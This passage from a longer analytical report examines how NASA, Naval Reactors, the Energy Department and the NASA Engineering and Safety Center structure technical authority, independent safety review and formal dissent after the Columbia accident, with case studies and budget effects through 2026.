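Up to five people therefore stand between the engineer and the Administrator, compared with two or three under the warrant system. An agency with so many projects needs each of them to be able to resolve problems without passing them up, but this also lets each of them filter out a warning. On Columbia, a warning was lost in fewer steps. The three branches offer some protection, since a danger that the engineering branch plays down may still reach the top through safety or medicine. But all three pass through the same centre director, who could weaken a warning in every branch.

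The technical and programme lines also meet below the Administrator, because the heads of the mission directorates, which run NASA's programmes, report to the associate administrator too. A dispute can therefore be settled by someone who answers for delivering missions, but he has many programmes to consider and so less reason to protect any one launch date.

### The review of 2017–18

In February 2017 NASA began a review of whether this arrangement still met the accident board's intent. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018), a decision memo from a wider assessment of the agency's business services, records the outcome. The review team consulted the three technical authorities, the programmes they oversee and the field centres, among others. It originally recommended narrowing the scope of formal technical authority. After reading the comments, NASA's Mission Support Council rejected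 this in April 2018 and left the scope and structure unchanged.

The council also kept the existing model of independent funding, but its follow-up orders suggest that it was untidy. The council told the chief financial officer to define a minimum core of technical authority work to fund independently, and to look for gaps and possible excess. It also ordered updates to NASA's funding documents so that they would match what the agency was doing. The board had asked for direct funding from headquarters fifteen years earlier, but NASA still had to work out which parts of the authority needed it.

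The medical branch was in the weakest position. NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018), which the council approved that September, confirmed that the structure would not change but called for a plan by February 2019 to address a funding risk in that branch. A branch can have its own chief and the right to refuse waivers but still lack the money to examine what it is approving.

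The council also asked NASA to clarify roles, including the role of the director of Johnson Space Center in accepting risks to crews. It wanted NASA to explain to its workforce how to escalate a disagreement, and to teach younger staff about Columbia and Challenger. By 2018 many engineers had joined the agency after both accidents.

NASA's decision to keep the arrangement is only modest evidence that it works. The memos list decisions and deadlines but do not record whether the review team thought the board's intent had been met. The three officials who led the branches were among those consulted, and they were also responsible for carrying out the decisions. The decision does show that technical authority had enough support inside NASA to survive a proposal to narrow its scope. The warrant system had depended much more on one Administrator and his chief engineer, and their successors began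 to replace it less than two years after it started.

### Directives and staff cuts

NASA sets out the current arrangement in its governance handbook, NPD 1000.0C, and its rules for managing space flight projects, NPR 7120.5F. Its public description of technical authority refers to both but is undated, so readers cannot tell from it whether the reorganisations of 2025 and 2026 changed the chain of authority.

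Staff cuts could weaken the authority even if the directives stay the same. NASA lost roughly a fifth of its civil servants in 2025, largely through voluntary departures, and people close to retirement are often the experts a centre director would choose as technical authorities. A directive can require a named engineer for each project without ensuring that the engineer has enough experience or enough colleagues to check the programme's analysis. To judge the arrangement after the cuts, an assessor would need to know who holds delegated authority at each centre, how many projects each person covers, and which budget pays for their time.

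## Keeping design and safety in one line: Naval Reactors

Both of NASA's arrangements put the people who guard the safety requirements and the people who run the programme in separate lines of authority. Naval Reactors, the US office responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, puts them in one organisation under one director. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948. Its engineers oversee the design of the reactors, approve changes to them, train the crews, inspect the work and are responsible for safety until disposal. NASA officials first met its staff in October 2002, four months before the loss of Columbia, through the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange. They found that its safety section was small and had no veto.

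### What the office is independent of

In October 2003 Congress looked for models that NASA could follow. The House Science Committee's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* lists Naval Reactors among the organisations that members questioned about how to build an independent safety regime. Bowman, its director at the time, described a different approach in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*. He said that safety was "mainstreamed", meaning that everyone from suppliers to operators was responsible for it, and that no "segregated safety department" imposed it on the rest. He recalled that, as the Navy's chief of personnel, he had told a gathering of equal opportunity staff that he planned to put them out of their jobs, because a good organisation would not need specialists to remind managers to do what was right.

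The safety section was one of about 25 at headquarters, and NASA (2003) described it as "one of many equals" in technical decisions. Its head managed no reactor system, so he had little reason to trade safety against cost. His staff analysed worst-case accidents, kept the record of past problems and dealt with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors. Bowman also relied on them to check that the other engineers were not "normalizing" threats to safety. If they objected to a proposal and could not settle the matter with its author, the dispute went to the director, as a dispute with any other section would.

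The director of Naval Reactors sets the requirements for a reactor plant and is also responsible for delivering it, so the office is not a technical authority in the strict sense. The project officers who watch cost and schedule report to him. NASA's account treats this as a protection, because the office manages its own reactor work and no outside programme manager can press its engineers about cost or schedule.

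The office is independent of the people who want the ship at sea, including the shipyards that build it, the other parts of the Navy that buy and maintain it, and the fleet commanders who operate it. None of them can start up a new reactor without the director's personal permission. The phrase "independent safety line" therefore fairly describes the office's relations with the fleet and the shipbuilders, but it is misleading about its relations with engineering. Someone who took the phrase literally would set up a department to review other people's designs, which is the arrangement Bowman said he avoided. The Navy uses both approaches, since SUBSAFE divides similar duties among three offices.

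### The legal basis

Rickover ran the office for almost 34 years, and much of its authority could have left with him. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve that authority, and Congress wrote the order's provisions into law in 1984 and 1999. Those provisions make the director responsible for all aspects of naval nuclear propulsion, from research to disposal, including setting and enforcing safety standards. The director also has a say in choosing the people who operate the plants.

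The director is both a four-star admiral in the Navy and a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that oversees nuclear weapons. Rickover wanted authority in both places because the Navy designed and operated the ships, while the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's forerunner, was responsible for reactor research. With only one post, he would have needed another agency's agreement for half the work. The director also has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy.

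The director serves an eight-year term, which NASA called the longest fixed term in the US military. John Conway, who chaired the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, told a hearing in September 2003 that the long term was essential to the office's continuity. The board is a federal body that oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. A director with eight years in office can expect to deal with the consequences of many of his decisions and to outlast most of the officials who might press him to hurry. The statute also makes it hard for a new superior to reorganise the office, a protection that NASA's warrant system lacked.

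### How engineers reach a decision

Naval Reactors headquarters had about 380 staff in 2003. NASA counted 300 of them as engineers, but the deputy director, Thomas Beckett, told the nuclear safety board that roughly half were technical. Normally only a section head and a group head stood between an engineer and the director, a much shorter chain than NASA's today. NASA counted about 40 people who reported directly to the director, including those in field offices and at contractors, while Bowman counted about 50.

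Many technical proposals came from two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, which employed about 5,500 people and worked only for Naval Reactors. If a laboratory wanted to change a pump, for example, its engineers wrote a recommendation without first asking headquarters what it would accept, so that the laboratory had to form its own judgement. They had to record any dissenting view and explain why they did not adopt it.

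At headquarters, the engineer responsible for the pump collects comments, decides on an answer and circulates the complete reply. He lists the colleagues who must concur, and anyone who receives a copy can ask him to add a name. Each listed colleague considers whether the change is sound in his own field and suitable overall. The director gets a pink copy at the same time and can hold the reply. If the engineers and their section heads cannot agree, the objectors write a dissent, and the director hears both sides before he decides or orders more work. Nobody may act on an e-mail. The laboratory is expected to object if it finds a technical mistake in the reply.

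The director of Naval Reactors sees the engineer's own text before anyone has shortened it, and any unresolved dissent in the objector's own words. Columbia's mission managers had only a spoken summary. According to the House Science Committee, Bowman testified that he learned of all safety issues as they happened, without layers of management filtering them. His testimony is limited evidence that nothing was filtered, because a director would not know about warnings that never reached him.

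A questioner at the nuclear safety board's hearing asked why so much central control did not create a huge bottleneck. Storm Kauffman, who headed the safety section, replied that his colleagues put urgent problems at sea first, and sometimes gave a ship a cautious interim answer that they relaxed later. Earlier that year they had spent about 36 hours on a doubtful circuit before restricting how crews could operate the plant. Staff then worked overtime on a permanent repair so they could lift the restriction.

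Another reason Beckett gave was that the office refused waiver requests by default. When a waiver did seem justified, the engineers usually concluded that the requirement had been too narrow and widened it. This looks uncomfortably like the way the shuttle programme kept rewriting its debris rule to suit the tank. But at Naval Reactors, engineers who expect to answer for the plant throughout their careers must agree to the change. The office also limits itself to requirements that a plant can meet, whereas NASA admitted that many of its requirements were really goals, some known to be unachievable. Few outsiders can judge whether the engineers had good reasons to widen a particular requirement, though, because most of the requirements are secret.

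### Resident representatives and audits

Naval Reactors had about 70 people at each laboratory and between 6 and 20 at each shipyard, all of whom belonged to headquarters. The senior staff who led these field offices often returned to top jobs at headquarters, so their careers did not depend on pleasing the shipyard.

The head of each field office spoke privately with the director at least every two weeks and sent him a letter. The contractors' general managers reported just as often. Captains of nuclear ships wrote every quarter, or every month during maintenance. News of a problem therefore reached headquarters by several routes, which Kauffman compared to a race to report it first. A shipyard manager has little to gain from playing down a fault if the resident representative is about to describe it to the admiral.

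Naval Reactors' representatives could stop unsafe work. If one ordered a training reactor shut down, its operators needed the director's agreement to restart it. Kauffman said orders to stop work were very infrequent, because sites knew how serious they were and usually stopped the work themselves. Tests on a new ship's reactor required unanimous agreement among representatives of the shipyard, the laboratory, the crew and Naval Reactors, and any of them could halt an operation.

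The office had no professional auditors. Instead, the engineers responsible for a requirement went to see whether people were following it and whether it worked in practice. Sites also had to assess themselves, and when the engineers found a problem that a site had missed, they treated it as a fault in the site's self-assessment. This meant that experts did the checking, but an engineer who audits compliance with his own requirement is poorly placed to notice that the requirement itself is wrong.

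### Rickover's principles

Rickover believed that only an individual could be responsible. A person could delegate or share responsibility but still held all of it. If nobody could point to the person responsible when something went wrong, he argued, then nobody had ever really been responsible. This is the main argument against having a powerful safety department, which would let designers assume that safety was someone else's job.

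Rickover wanted his staff to be able to argue against their own position as forcefully as for it, and in writing, because people notice weaknesses on the page that they miss in conversation. Bowman said he gave a minority opinion the same weight as the consensus, and Kauffman recalled that the admiral often refused to believe that everyone had agreed. Rickover had his officers wear civilian clothes at headquarters so that an ensign who was an expert on materials could argue with a captain who was not.

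Kauffman conceded that most of the minority opinions involved very minor differences. The staff may have settled the bigger disagreements earlier, or people who had trained and worked together for decades may have come to think alike.

Almost every manager, including the public affairs officer, had technical training. Eggenberger (2007), who by then chaired the nuclear safety board, wrote to the office that technical competence came first among the principles Rickover set out after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, and called it the linchpin of safe operation. But Rickover told Congress that choosing one element as the key would not work, because each depended on all the others.

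Training included the study of accidents at other organisations. From 1996, Knolls ran a seminar on the loss of Challenger that drew on Diane Vaughan's book, and more than 5,000 people had taken it by 2003. In May of that year, the Navy's engineers taught the 143rd session to 15 senior NASA managers.

### The safety record

By 2003, naval reactors had run for more than 5,400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) and driven ships over 128 million miles. Bowman testified that there had been no reactor accident and no measurable harm to human health or the environment. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002) credited the office with keeping its workers' radiation exposure significantly lower than that of Energy Department workers as a whole.

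Things still went wrong at Naval Reactors. By 1991 there were about 12,000 incident reports from nine land-based prototype reactors. The General Accounting Office read more than 1,700 of them that year and found mostly trivial events, such as blown fuses and loose wires. So many reports of small faults suggest that people were willing to report them.

The measure also leaves out some of what a crew would call safety. The loss of USS Thresher does not count as a reactor accident, although its reactor shut down when the submarine most needed power. Kauffman acknowledged that his office had to balance the safety of the reactor, the ship, the crew and the public, and that one set of requirements could not ensure all four.

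A clean record is also consistent with a wide range of accident rates. If accidents happened at random, on average once every 1,800 reactor-years, the Navy could have expected three by 2003 but would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none. At that rate, the 103 reactors it then had would have an accident about every 17 years. The real rate may be far lower, but showing this would require evidence about the design and the near misses as well as the absence of accidents.

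### How much of the record is due to the structure

Part of the credit belongs to the technology. NASA noted that naval reactors have large safety margins and respond slowly, so a failure is unlikely to cause major damage quickly, while a fault on the shuttle could soon destroy it. The Navy had also learned from 27 plant designs over five decades. But maturity cannot explain the early years, when the technology was new and Rickover's organisation was already in place. The first prototype, in the early 1950s, had so many safety interlocks that it would not run, and Rickover disabled some of them. Beckett told this story as an example of sensible judgement, and the outcome supports him. The story also shows one man, responsible for both safety and output, deciding how much of one to give up for the other.

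Bowman said that if his office needed more time or money, it asked for it. An organisation with steady funding can do this more easily than one that has to win its budget each year by meeting a launch date. The laboratories' contractors earned a fixed fee with no bonus for speed, although shipbuilding contracts did reward good performance on cost and schedule. Beckett denied that the office was free of pressure and said it too had to do more with less, but the Navy had no rival supplier that could offer it a reactor sooner.

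The effect of the people is just as hard to separate from that of the structure. The director interviewed every candidate for the engineering staff. Recruits committed to five years, after which the office invited the best to stay, and section heads averaged more than 25 years' experience in the programme. Such people might run a conventional safety department well too. An employer whose engineers change jobs every two or three years would struggle to make them feel responsible for a design throughout its life.

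All of this comes from a single case, and nobody has run the same reactors with the same staff and a separate safety department, so it is unclear how much the unified structure contributed. Beckett warned the nuclear safety board that the lessons might not transfer to an organisation with a different mission, culture, leadership or experience.

The structure also depends heavily on the director. He chooses the staff, settles their disputes and approves the trade-offs, and his term is eight years by law. In 2003, only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee reviewed the plants' safety from outside, and they mainly reviewed new designs. A mistake shared by the director and his staff could go uncorrected for a long time, so an organisation that copies this structure probably needs more outside review than Naval Reactors had.

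### The Energy Department's attempt to copy it

The Energy Department tried to apply some of these lessons to its other nuclear facilities after two warnings, the Columbia accident and the damage at Davis-Besse, a commercial nuclear power station in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there found that acid from a leak had eaten a hole in the top of the reactor vessel. The department's *Lessons Learned from the Columbia Space Shuttle Accident and Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure-Vessel* (2005) describes how the acid went through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

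At the time, the department was planning to move safety oversight from its headquarters to field offices and contractors. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board held eight public hearings on the plan, including the one at which Beckett and Kauffman spoke, and was not convinced. Its *Recommendation 2004-1 to the Secretary of Energy* (2004) warned of growing emphasis on productivity, less central oversight and a loss of technical knowledge at senior levels. It cited a fire at Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant, where staff had used a generic procedure for efficiency instead of one that dealt with the specific hazards.

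The recommendation was for the department to learn from Naval Reactors and have a central, technically competent authority over nuclear safety requirements, standards and waivers. Field offices were to receive safety powers only once they had the expertise to use them.

The Department of Energy accepted this in July 2004 and sent a plan in December. In the covering letter, it promised central technical authorities with a "strong and active role". The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2005) rejected the plan in February, saying the authorities it described could not prevent the kind of errors that led to the loss of Columbia.

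The plan divided a job the board had wanted kept in one place. It created one authority for the National Nuclear Security Administration and another for the department's energy, science and environmental work. The department's safety office kept control of requirements, standards and some waivers, which in the board's view made it a third authority. The plan provided 15 to 20 support staff for the whole department, and one of the authorities would have had to borrow his staff from the safety office. The board could not tell whether the authorities would have any say over safety research budgets or the start-up of dangerous operations, or whether they would even have free access to the sites.

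The department also lacked the expertise that Naval Reactors depends on. Only about 70 of the 250 headquarters staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration, and about 10 of the 330 in the environmental clean-up office, were enrolled in the technical qualification programme. A central authority with few qualified engineers would have to accept much of what the contractors told it.

The board did not want a complete copy of Naval Reactors either. It criticised the plan for not separating the department's role as owner and customer from its role in making sure people met the safety requirements, and called this separation the key to safety. Naval Reactors has both roles and relies on the competence of its staff to balance them. The board may have thought this too risky for a department with so many unqualified managers, although it does not make that argument in its letter.

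The department sent a more detailed plan in June 2005. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2005) accepted it in August with conditions and expected a significant improvement in oversight. By then the Secretary of Energy had signed off on the new authorities' formal duties.

The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Status Report of Recommendations from the NNSA Lessons Learned Review* (2005) shows how one part of the department carried out the reform. The NNSA appointed a Chief of Defense Nuclear Safety to support its central technical authority, and the acting chief visited Naval Reactors for ideas about the new office. The office began a programme to review safety at each site every two years. It dealt only with nuclear hazards, so that everyday industrial accidents, which had caused all of the department's deaths, would not draw attention away from rare disasters.

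Another proposal called for a council of experienced safety professionals to guide the agency. The agency's senior line managers decided that they were the council, with the new nuclear safety staff in support, and marked the action complete. Rickover also made line managers responsible for safety, but his had spent their careers learning about reactors. Naval Reactors had been part of the agency all along, and the agency's review had left it out because its safety programme was already strong.

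The nuclear safety board held more public sessions on the reforms in 2010 and 2011. It closed the recommendation in May 2014, as reported in ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Closes Nuclear Safety Oversight Recommendation* (2014). The recommendation had helped to revive the department's safety management system, but the board had not fully verified the part of the plan on the government's own ability to oversee safety. Its chairman, Peter Winokur, cited recent failures of federal oversight at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground nuclear waste store in New Mexico. He gave the department six months to report on how well it could oversee dangerous nuclear work and how it would judge whether that oversight was effective.

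## Giving safety its own engineers and tests: the NASA Engineering and Safety Center

A technical authority that cannot run its own tests has to judge a programme on the programme's own data. During Columbia's flight, the engineers' only figures for the foam damage came from the Crater model and from old tests with ice. A safety officer with a veto could have questioned both, but he would have had no other figures to offer, and a manager who wanted to go ahead could have told him he had no evidence for his doubts.

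The accident board had a block of foam fired at a panel from a shuttle's leading edge, at about the speed of the real strike. The foam broke a hole roughly 16 inches across. Some NASA managers had doubted that light foam could do such damage, and the test largely ended the argument.

NASA created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) in 2003 so that its safety staff could get evidence of this kind before an accident. NESC's management plan (NASA, 2003), which took effect that November, cites the board's finding that NASA's safety organisations lacked the expertise and resources to review programmes independently. NESC is based at Langley Research Center in Virginia and has staff at the other field centres. According to a NASA statement carried by SpaceNews in 2004, no single programme funds NESC, an arrangement meant to keep its assessments free of bias about schedule or cost.

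### From a request to a report

Suppose an engineer at Johnson Space Center doubts a programme's estimate of how long a spacecraft's hatch seal will last. Under the 2003 plan, he could take this to NESC's chief engineer at Johnson, who would work full time for NESC but sit on the programme's technical boards without a vote. He could also send the request anonymously through a website. Safety staff, engineering managers, centre directors and NASA's senior managers could ask for an assessment too.

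NESC's own engineers look for trends in problems and near misses across programmes. They can examine a serious risk without waiting for a request, even if the programme does not want a review. This matters because a programme that is confident in its analysis has little reason to ask for a second one.

The request goes to the NESC Review Board, which the director chairs. Its members include the heads of NESC's technical disciplines, its chief engineers from the field centres, an astronaut and someone from the office of NASA's chief engineer. They score the problem from one to five for likelihood and for consequences, and give priority to the highest risks. But they must estimate the likelihood before anyone has done the tests, and in January 2003 most shuttle managers would have given a foam strike a low score. The plan's standard checklist of questions is meant to address this by bringing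 out the less obvious risks.

If the hatch seal raises only a question about materials, NESC's head of materials leads the assessment. If it also involves heat, structures and software, one of the principal engineers at Langley leads it instead. The leader draws on standing groups of specialists in each discipline. Most work at NASA's ten centres, and others come from universities, industry, national laboratories and other parts of the government. The NASA specialists do their normal jobs until NESC needs them, and NESC then pays for their time and any facilities they use.

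NESC can therefore call on far more expertise than it could employ. But its director has to negotiate with the centres' engineering managers over whose work comes first, and a specialist may have to criticise a programme that supports many of his colleagues. The plan nonetheless called for NESC's staff to stay prominent in their home organisations, because engineers who lose touch with current projects soon know less than the people they are checking. To protect NESC's independence, the plan also called for periodic outside reviews and suggested limiting senior leaders to two years, with up to three one-year extensions.

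Another rule keeps NESC's specialists from reviewing their own solutions. A programme with a very hard problem can ask them to work on it directly, but the programme then pays for them and an outside team does the independent review. Specialists who help in this way cannot later assess the same issue for NESC.

The team leader writes a plan with a schedule, briefs the programme and runs the necessary tests and analysis. The review board examines the work while it is still going on. The team then briefs the programme on the results and writes a final report. NESC can also inspect items such as computer models or test procedures at short notice, without the first briefing, before anyone has found a fault in them. The programme then gets a chance to correct what the inspectors find before NESC publishes.

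Every team has to look for dissenting opinions, record them in its report and explain how it dealt with them. The review board must approve the report before it goes to whoever asked for the work, such as the head of safety, the chief engineer or a centre director. For the engineer at Johnson, this means senior officials outside the programme can read the full analysis and any disagreement about it.

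NESC also circulates its findings across the agency so that other programmes can learn from them. Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004) describes the first four reports, which Ralph Roe, NESC's first director, presented to senior leaders before briefing reporters. The reports contained technical findings and reminders to listen to dissenters and limit workloads. Publication gives a programme some reason to respond, since other engineers can see the advice it received.

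### CALIPSO's fuel system

NESC's first assessment, in November 2003, concerned CALIPSO, a satellite for studying clouds and airborne particles. Its propulsion system used mechanical fittings to contain highly toxic propellant, where NASA would normally have used welds. A leak could have endangered the mission and people working on the satellite before launch. NASA asked NESC to review the design and estimate the risk.

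The team built a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the accident and works backwards through every combination of failures that could cause it. For each route to a leak, the engineers checked whether the manufacturer had suitable controls while building the system. The method requires evidence that the design is safe, because a route without a control counts as a gap even if no fitting has ever leaked. It also works when the hardware already exists and replacing it would be expensive.

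According to NASA, the assessment gave the agency and the CALIPSO programme the data they needed to decide whether the mission was safe to fly. The satellite launched in April 2006. NASA does not claim that the programme would have decided differently without NESC, so the case shows that the assessment informed the decision but does not clearly show that it changed it. Clear public examples of NESC reversing a programme's decision are hard to find. This may be partly because a programme that takes advice early changes its design, and nobody records the decision it would otherwise have made.

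The shuttle's last flight, in 2011, is an example of NESC influencing a programme's plans. NASA had by then retired the other orbiters, so no second shuttle could rescue the crew if Atlantis was damaged. Patrick Forrester, then NESC's chief astronaut, recalls in NASA's *Astronauts’ Perspectives on NESC Contributions to Mission Safety and Success* (2025) that he helped an NESC principal engineer assess other ways home. They worked out how the crew could stay on the space station and return in Russian Soyuz capsules.

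That advice helped the programme to fly. Managers have strong reasons to accept a rescue plan that removes an obstacle to launch, so its adoption is weak evidence of how they would treat advice to stop.

### Discovery's wing panels

In October 2007 NESC gave the shuttle programme advice that would have delayed the launch of Discovery, which was due to leave for the space station on 23 October on mission STS-120. The dispute concerned the reinforced carbon-carbon panels along the front of the orbiter's wings, the part that foam had broken on Columbia. A thin coating of silicon carbide keeps the carbon from burning away during re-entry, and engineers suspected that the coating no longer stuck properly on three of the 44 panels.

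Engineers can look for this damage with thermography, in which they heat the surface briefly and use an infrared camera to watch it cool. A patch where the coating has come loose cools more slowly. The shuttle's engineers had test data on the panels and experience of flying with them, and in August they concluded that Discovery could launch as it was.

Spaceflight Now reported that NESC engineers' continuing analysis of the test data did not support the accepted explanation for why the coating was degrading. If the explanation was wrong, nobody could predict how quickly the damage would grow or say how dangerous it was. Losing the coating during re-entry could have led to a catastrophic burn-through. NESC recommended replacing all three panels, two on the right wing and one on the left. Technicians could not do this at the launch pad, so the shuttle would have to roll back, as Bergin noted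 in *NASA reviewing showstopper for STS-120*.

The programme heard the recommendation at its review on 10 October, but the shuttle's engineers recommended launching on time, according to Spaceflight Now. NASA had just split its flight readiness review into two meetings, one for the programme and one for headquarters, to make it easier for mid-level engineers to speak. Senior managers at headquarters discussed the question on 16 October and kept the launch date. In a statement carried by SpaceNews, NASA said they had reviewed all the current engineering analysis. Space.com's *NASA: Space Shuttle Discovery on Track for Launch* reported that engineers were still trying to find out what caused the coating defects.

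*FRR approve October 23 launch date for STS-120* (Bergin, 2007) reported that NESC's thermography data came from another orbiter, Endeavour, and that managers played down the concern when they learned this. Endeavour's panels might have revealed how the coating fails in general, but they could not show the condition of Discovery's panels. Independent engineers need access to the actual hardware as well as a budget for tests, because otherwise the programme can object that they tested something else.

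Discovery launched on schedule and returned its crew safely on 7 November. The safe return doesn't settle the dispute, because NESC had said the danger was unpredictable, not that the panels would fail on the next flight. The shuttle had also survived many foam strikes before Columbia was lost. But NASA could not ground an orbiter every time engineers disagreed about the cause of a defect, and the shuttle's engineers had data to support their view.

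NASA handled the warning much better than it had on Columbia. The main point, that the engineers did not understand the damage, reached headquarters intact in a week. Bergin describes two NESC engineers dissenting through the chief engineer before the final decision. NESC had prevented filtering, but the managers could still disagree with what they heard.

### Whether advice is enough

NESC advises programmes and does not approve their decisions. Its founding plan gave it more power. During an assessment, NESC could set a condition that the programme had to meet before passing a chosen milestone, and only NESC could agree to lift it. For a critical safety problem, it could issue a "Stop Work" notice, which stayed in force until the programme's own board was satisfied and NESC's representative agreed. But in 2007 NESC made a recommendation and NASA launched without following it. NASA now describes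 NESC's mission as independent testing, analysis and assessment, and does not mention stopping work. The technical authorities hold the right to refuse an exception to a requirement.

Supporters of this arrangement think it keeps the advice honest and the programmes willing to ask for it. A manager who shows early, untidy results to someone with a veto risks a delay, so he may wait until the results look better. He risks less by showing them to an adviser. Mark Vande Hei, NESC's chief astronaut since 2023, says in the same NASA article that the space station programme has repeatedly called in its experts. He once asked them whether a battery risk was acceptable, knowing that NASA could fix it, but at a cost. His predecessor Scott Tingle valued NESC for staying out of the politics around a project. Both men are praising an organisation they have worked for, in an article it published, but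 even without their accounts it is plausible that managers would show early results more readily to an adviser.

Advisers also have less need to defend past decisions, because they assess designs without approving them. An engineer who approved a design last year may be slow to admit that new data count against it.

The objection is that a programme can use NESC when it wants help and ignore it when the advice is expensive to follow. The case of Discovery's panels fits this description, though managers at two levels heard the argument before rejecting it. A programme could also cite NESC's involvement as a sign of rigour, even if it had not followed NESC's recommendations. Forrester, by then head of the astronaut office, took comfort from NESC's involvement before the first crewed SpaceX flight. That comfort is justified only if somebody checks how the programme responded to the findings.

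The argument about candour is strongest during design, when a programme still has time to change course and NESC most needs to see unfinished work, and weaker just before a launch, when the evidence is already available and the cost of delay is highest. An organisation can accommodate both stages by keeping the investigators as advisers and giving their report to a technical authority that can refuse to proceed. The authority then has its own evidence, and the investigators do not have to defend an approval. This works only if the authority must respond to the report's findings before it signs the approval.

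### Budgets and staff since 2025

By 2025 NESC had completed nearly 1,400 assessments in 22 years, or about 64 a year. The total does not separate small reviews from large ones or show how often programmes took the advice.

NESC's own budget and headcount are harder to establish because NASA combines its funding with that of the technical authorities, the headquarters offices responsible for engineering, safety and health. In NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), the combined budget line falls from $196.1 million in 2024 to a requested $69.6 million in 2026, a cut of almost two-thirds, and stays there until 2030. NASA planned to "significantly reduce and restructure" both NESC and the group that independently checks NASA's software. It also wanted to organise technical authority around missions instead of field centres, which could bring the people who check the work closer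 to those who must deliver it.

Congress did not accept the proposed cut to the wider account that contains this line. That account has $3 billion for 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but it also pays for lawyers, security and communications, among other things, so NASA could reduce NESC's funding without reducing the total. The administration has since asked for just under $2 billion for 2027, a third less, according to The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*.

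A budget request can do damage even if Congress later rejects it. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) accuse NASA of carrying out the 2026 request before Congress had acted. Their report describes an aircraft project called EPFD. In May 2025 its manager told staff that the budget had eliminated the project and that NASA wanted it shut down by the end of September. NASA ended the project's contracts, and its staff moved to other work or left. Congress then funded the project and NASA revived it, but one of its two aircraft will not fly. This account is partisan and concerns a different part of the agency, but an organisation that depends on rare specialists would be just as hard to rebuild.

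The staff cuts of 2025 have probably reduced NESC's capacity, whatever happened to its budget, because it borrows its teams from NASA's centres. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in July 2026 that 25 of 36 NASA projects had noticed the effects of the cuts. When a centre is short of engineers, its managers are less willing to lend them, and the programmes that most need checking compete for the same engineers. NASA's administrator announced in February 2026 that the agency would start hiring again to fill gaps in skills.

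The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, reached a similar judgement about the whole agency. According to NASA's summary of the panel's 2025 annual report, the panel named staffing, budgets and technical authority among the connected causes of NASA's biggest challenges. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* describes the panel's concern that NASA is losing the technical oversight it needs for its lunar missions and the space station's last years.

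NESC has kept working, and NASA's *Latest NESC News* lists technical bulletins from September 2026 on aluminium alloys and on the danger of using hydrazine fuel that has frozen and thawed. Bulletins can draw on work that engineers finished years ago, so they are weak evidence that NESC could still assemble a large team quickly. A better measure would be how many requests its review board has turned down or postponed since 2025 because it could not staff them.

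## Direct reporting, formal dissent and the power to stop

An engineer with good evidence still has to get it to someone who can act on it. NASA's rules allow her to take a concern as far as the Administrator and entitle her to a written answer, but they give her much less power to delay the work while she waits. Three decisions about crewed flights since Columbia, in 2006, 2024 and 2026, show how those rights work in practice.

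### Advice, concurrence, veto and appeal

The same engineer can have binding authority over one item on a project board's agenda and be only an adviser on the next. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, written around 2007, uses a pressure tank to explain why. Suppose NASA requires such tanks to hold 1.5 times their working pressure, and a project unsure of a new composite material chooses to require 2 (the numbers are invented). If the project later switches to titanium, it can go back to 1.5 on its own authority, because it chose the extra margin itself. The technical authority has a seat on the board and can argue against the change, but the chair may treat the objection as advice from an experienced colleague. To go down to 1.25, the project must ask the technical authority responsible for NASA's requirement, and that decision is binding. The project manager can accept it, withdraw the request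 or appeal.

Under NASA's *NPR 7120.5F*, the technical authorities must agree before a project accepts a residual risk, the danger left after engineers have done what they can. If people could be hurt, the safety organisation must also find the risk acceptable, the people who will take it (or their representative) must consent, and the manager must formally accept it. An astronaut's consent does not replace the engineers' agreement, which is sensible because someone who has trained for years to fly a mission may be reluctant to refuse it.

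The four powers differ in what happens when their holder objects and when he keeps quiet:

| Power | If the holder objects | If the holder says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The manager can still go ahead | The manager can go ahead |
| Concurrence | The decision waits until the parties agree or a superior rules | The decision waits |
| Veto | The work stops unless a named superior overrules | The work goes ahead |
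| Appeal | Someone more senior decides, and the work may continue meanwhile | The original decision stands |

Refusing a waiver is the closest thing NASA has to a veto. It is stronger than a veto in one respect, because the project cannot use the lower figure until it gets an answer on the waiver.

### How a formal dissent climbs

Suppose a project decides to skip a vibration test on a fuel valve to save six weeks, and an engineer who works on the valve thinks this is a mistake. NASA's rules give her three choices. She can agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or raise a formal dissent. NASA's governance handbook (2020) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that she judges is not in the agency's best interest and is important enough for higher management to review. She can file one whatever her rank, but NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* warned staff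 that doing so was "a big deal". Telling the board that she would have done it differently does not count, because she has to ask specifically for the procedure.

A dissenter would normally begin with the technical authority for her field. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, describes him as a guide and mediator. Before anyone files a formal dissent, he should look for people who disagree, try to settle the matter within the project, and help the project manager understand the objection. Once she files, he helps her through the appeals and makes sure the data and the outcome are recorded.

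If there is time, she and the project manager write a single document. It sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, the likely effects, and what each recommends. A representative of each view must approve the text. The manager who receives it can see exactly where the two sides disagree, which is harder with two competing memos. However, the more powerful side may pressure the other into weakening its wording during drafting. In an emergency, they can present the case together orally and write it up afterwards.

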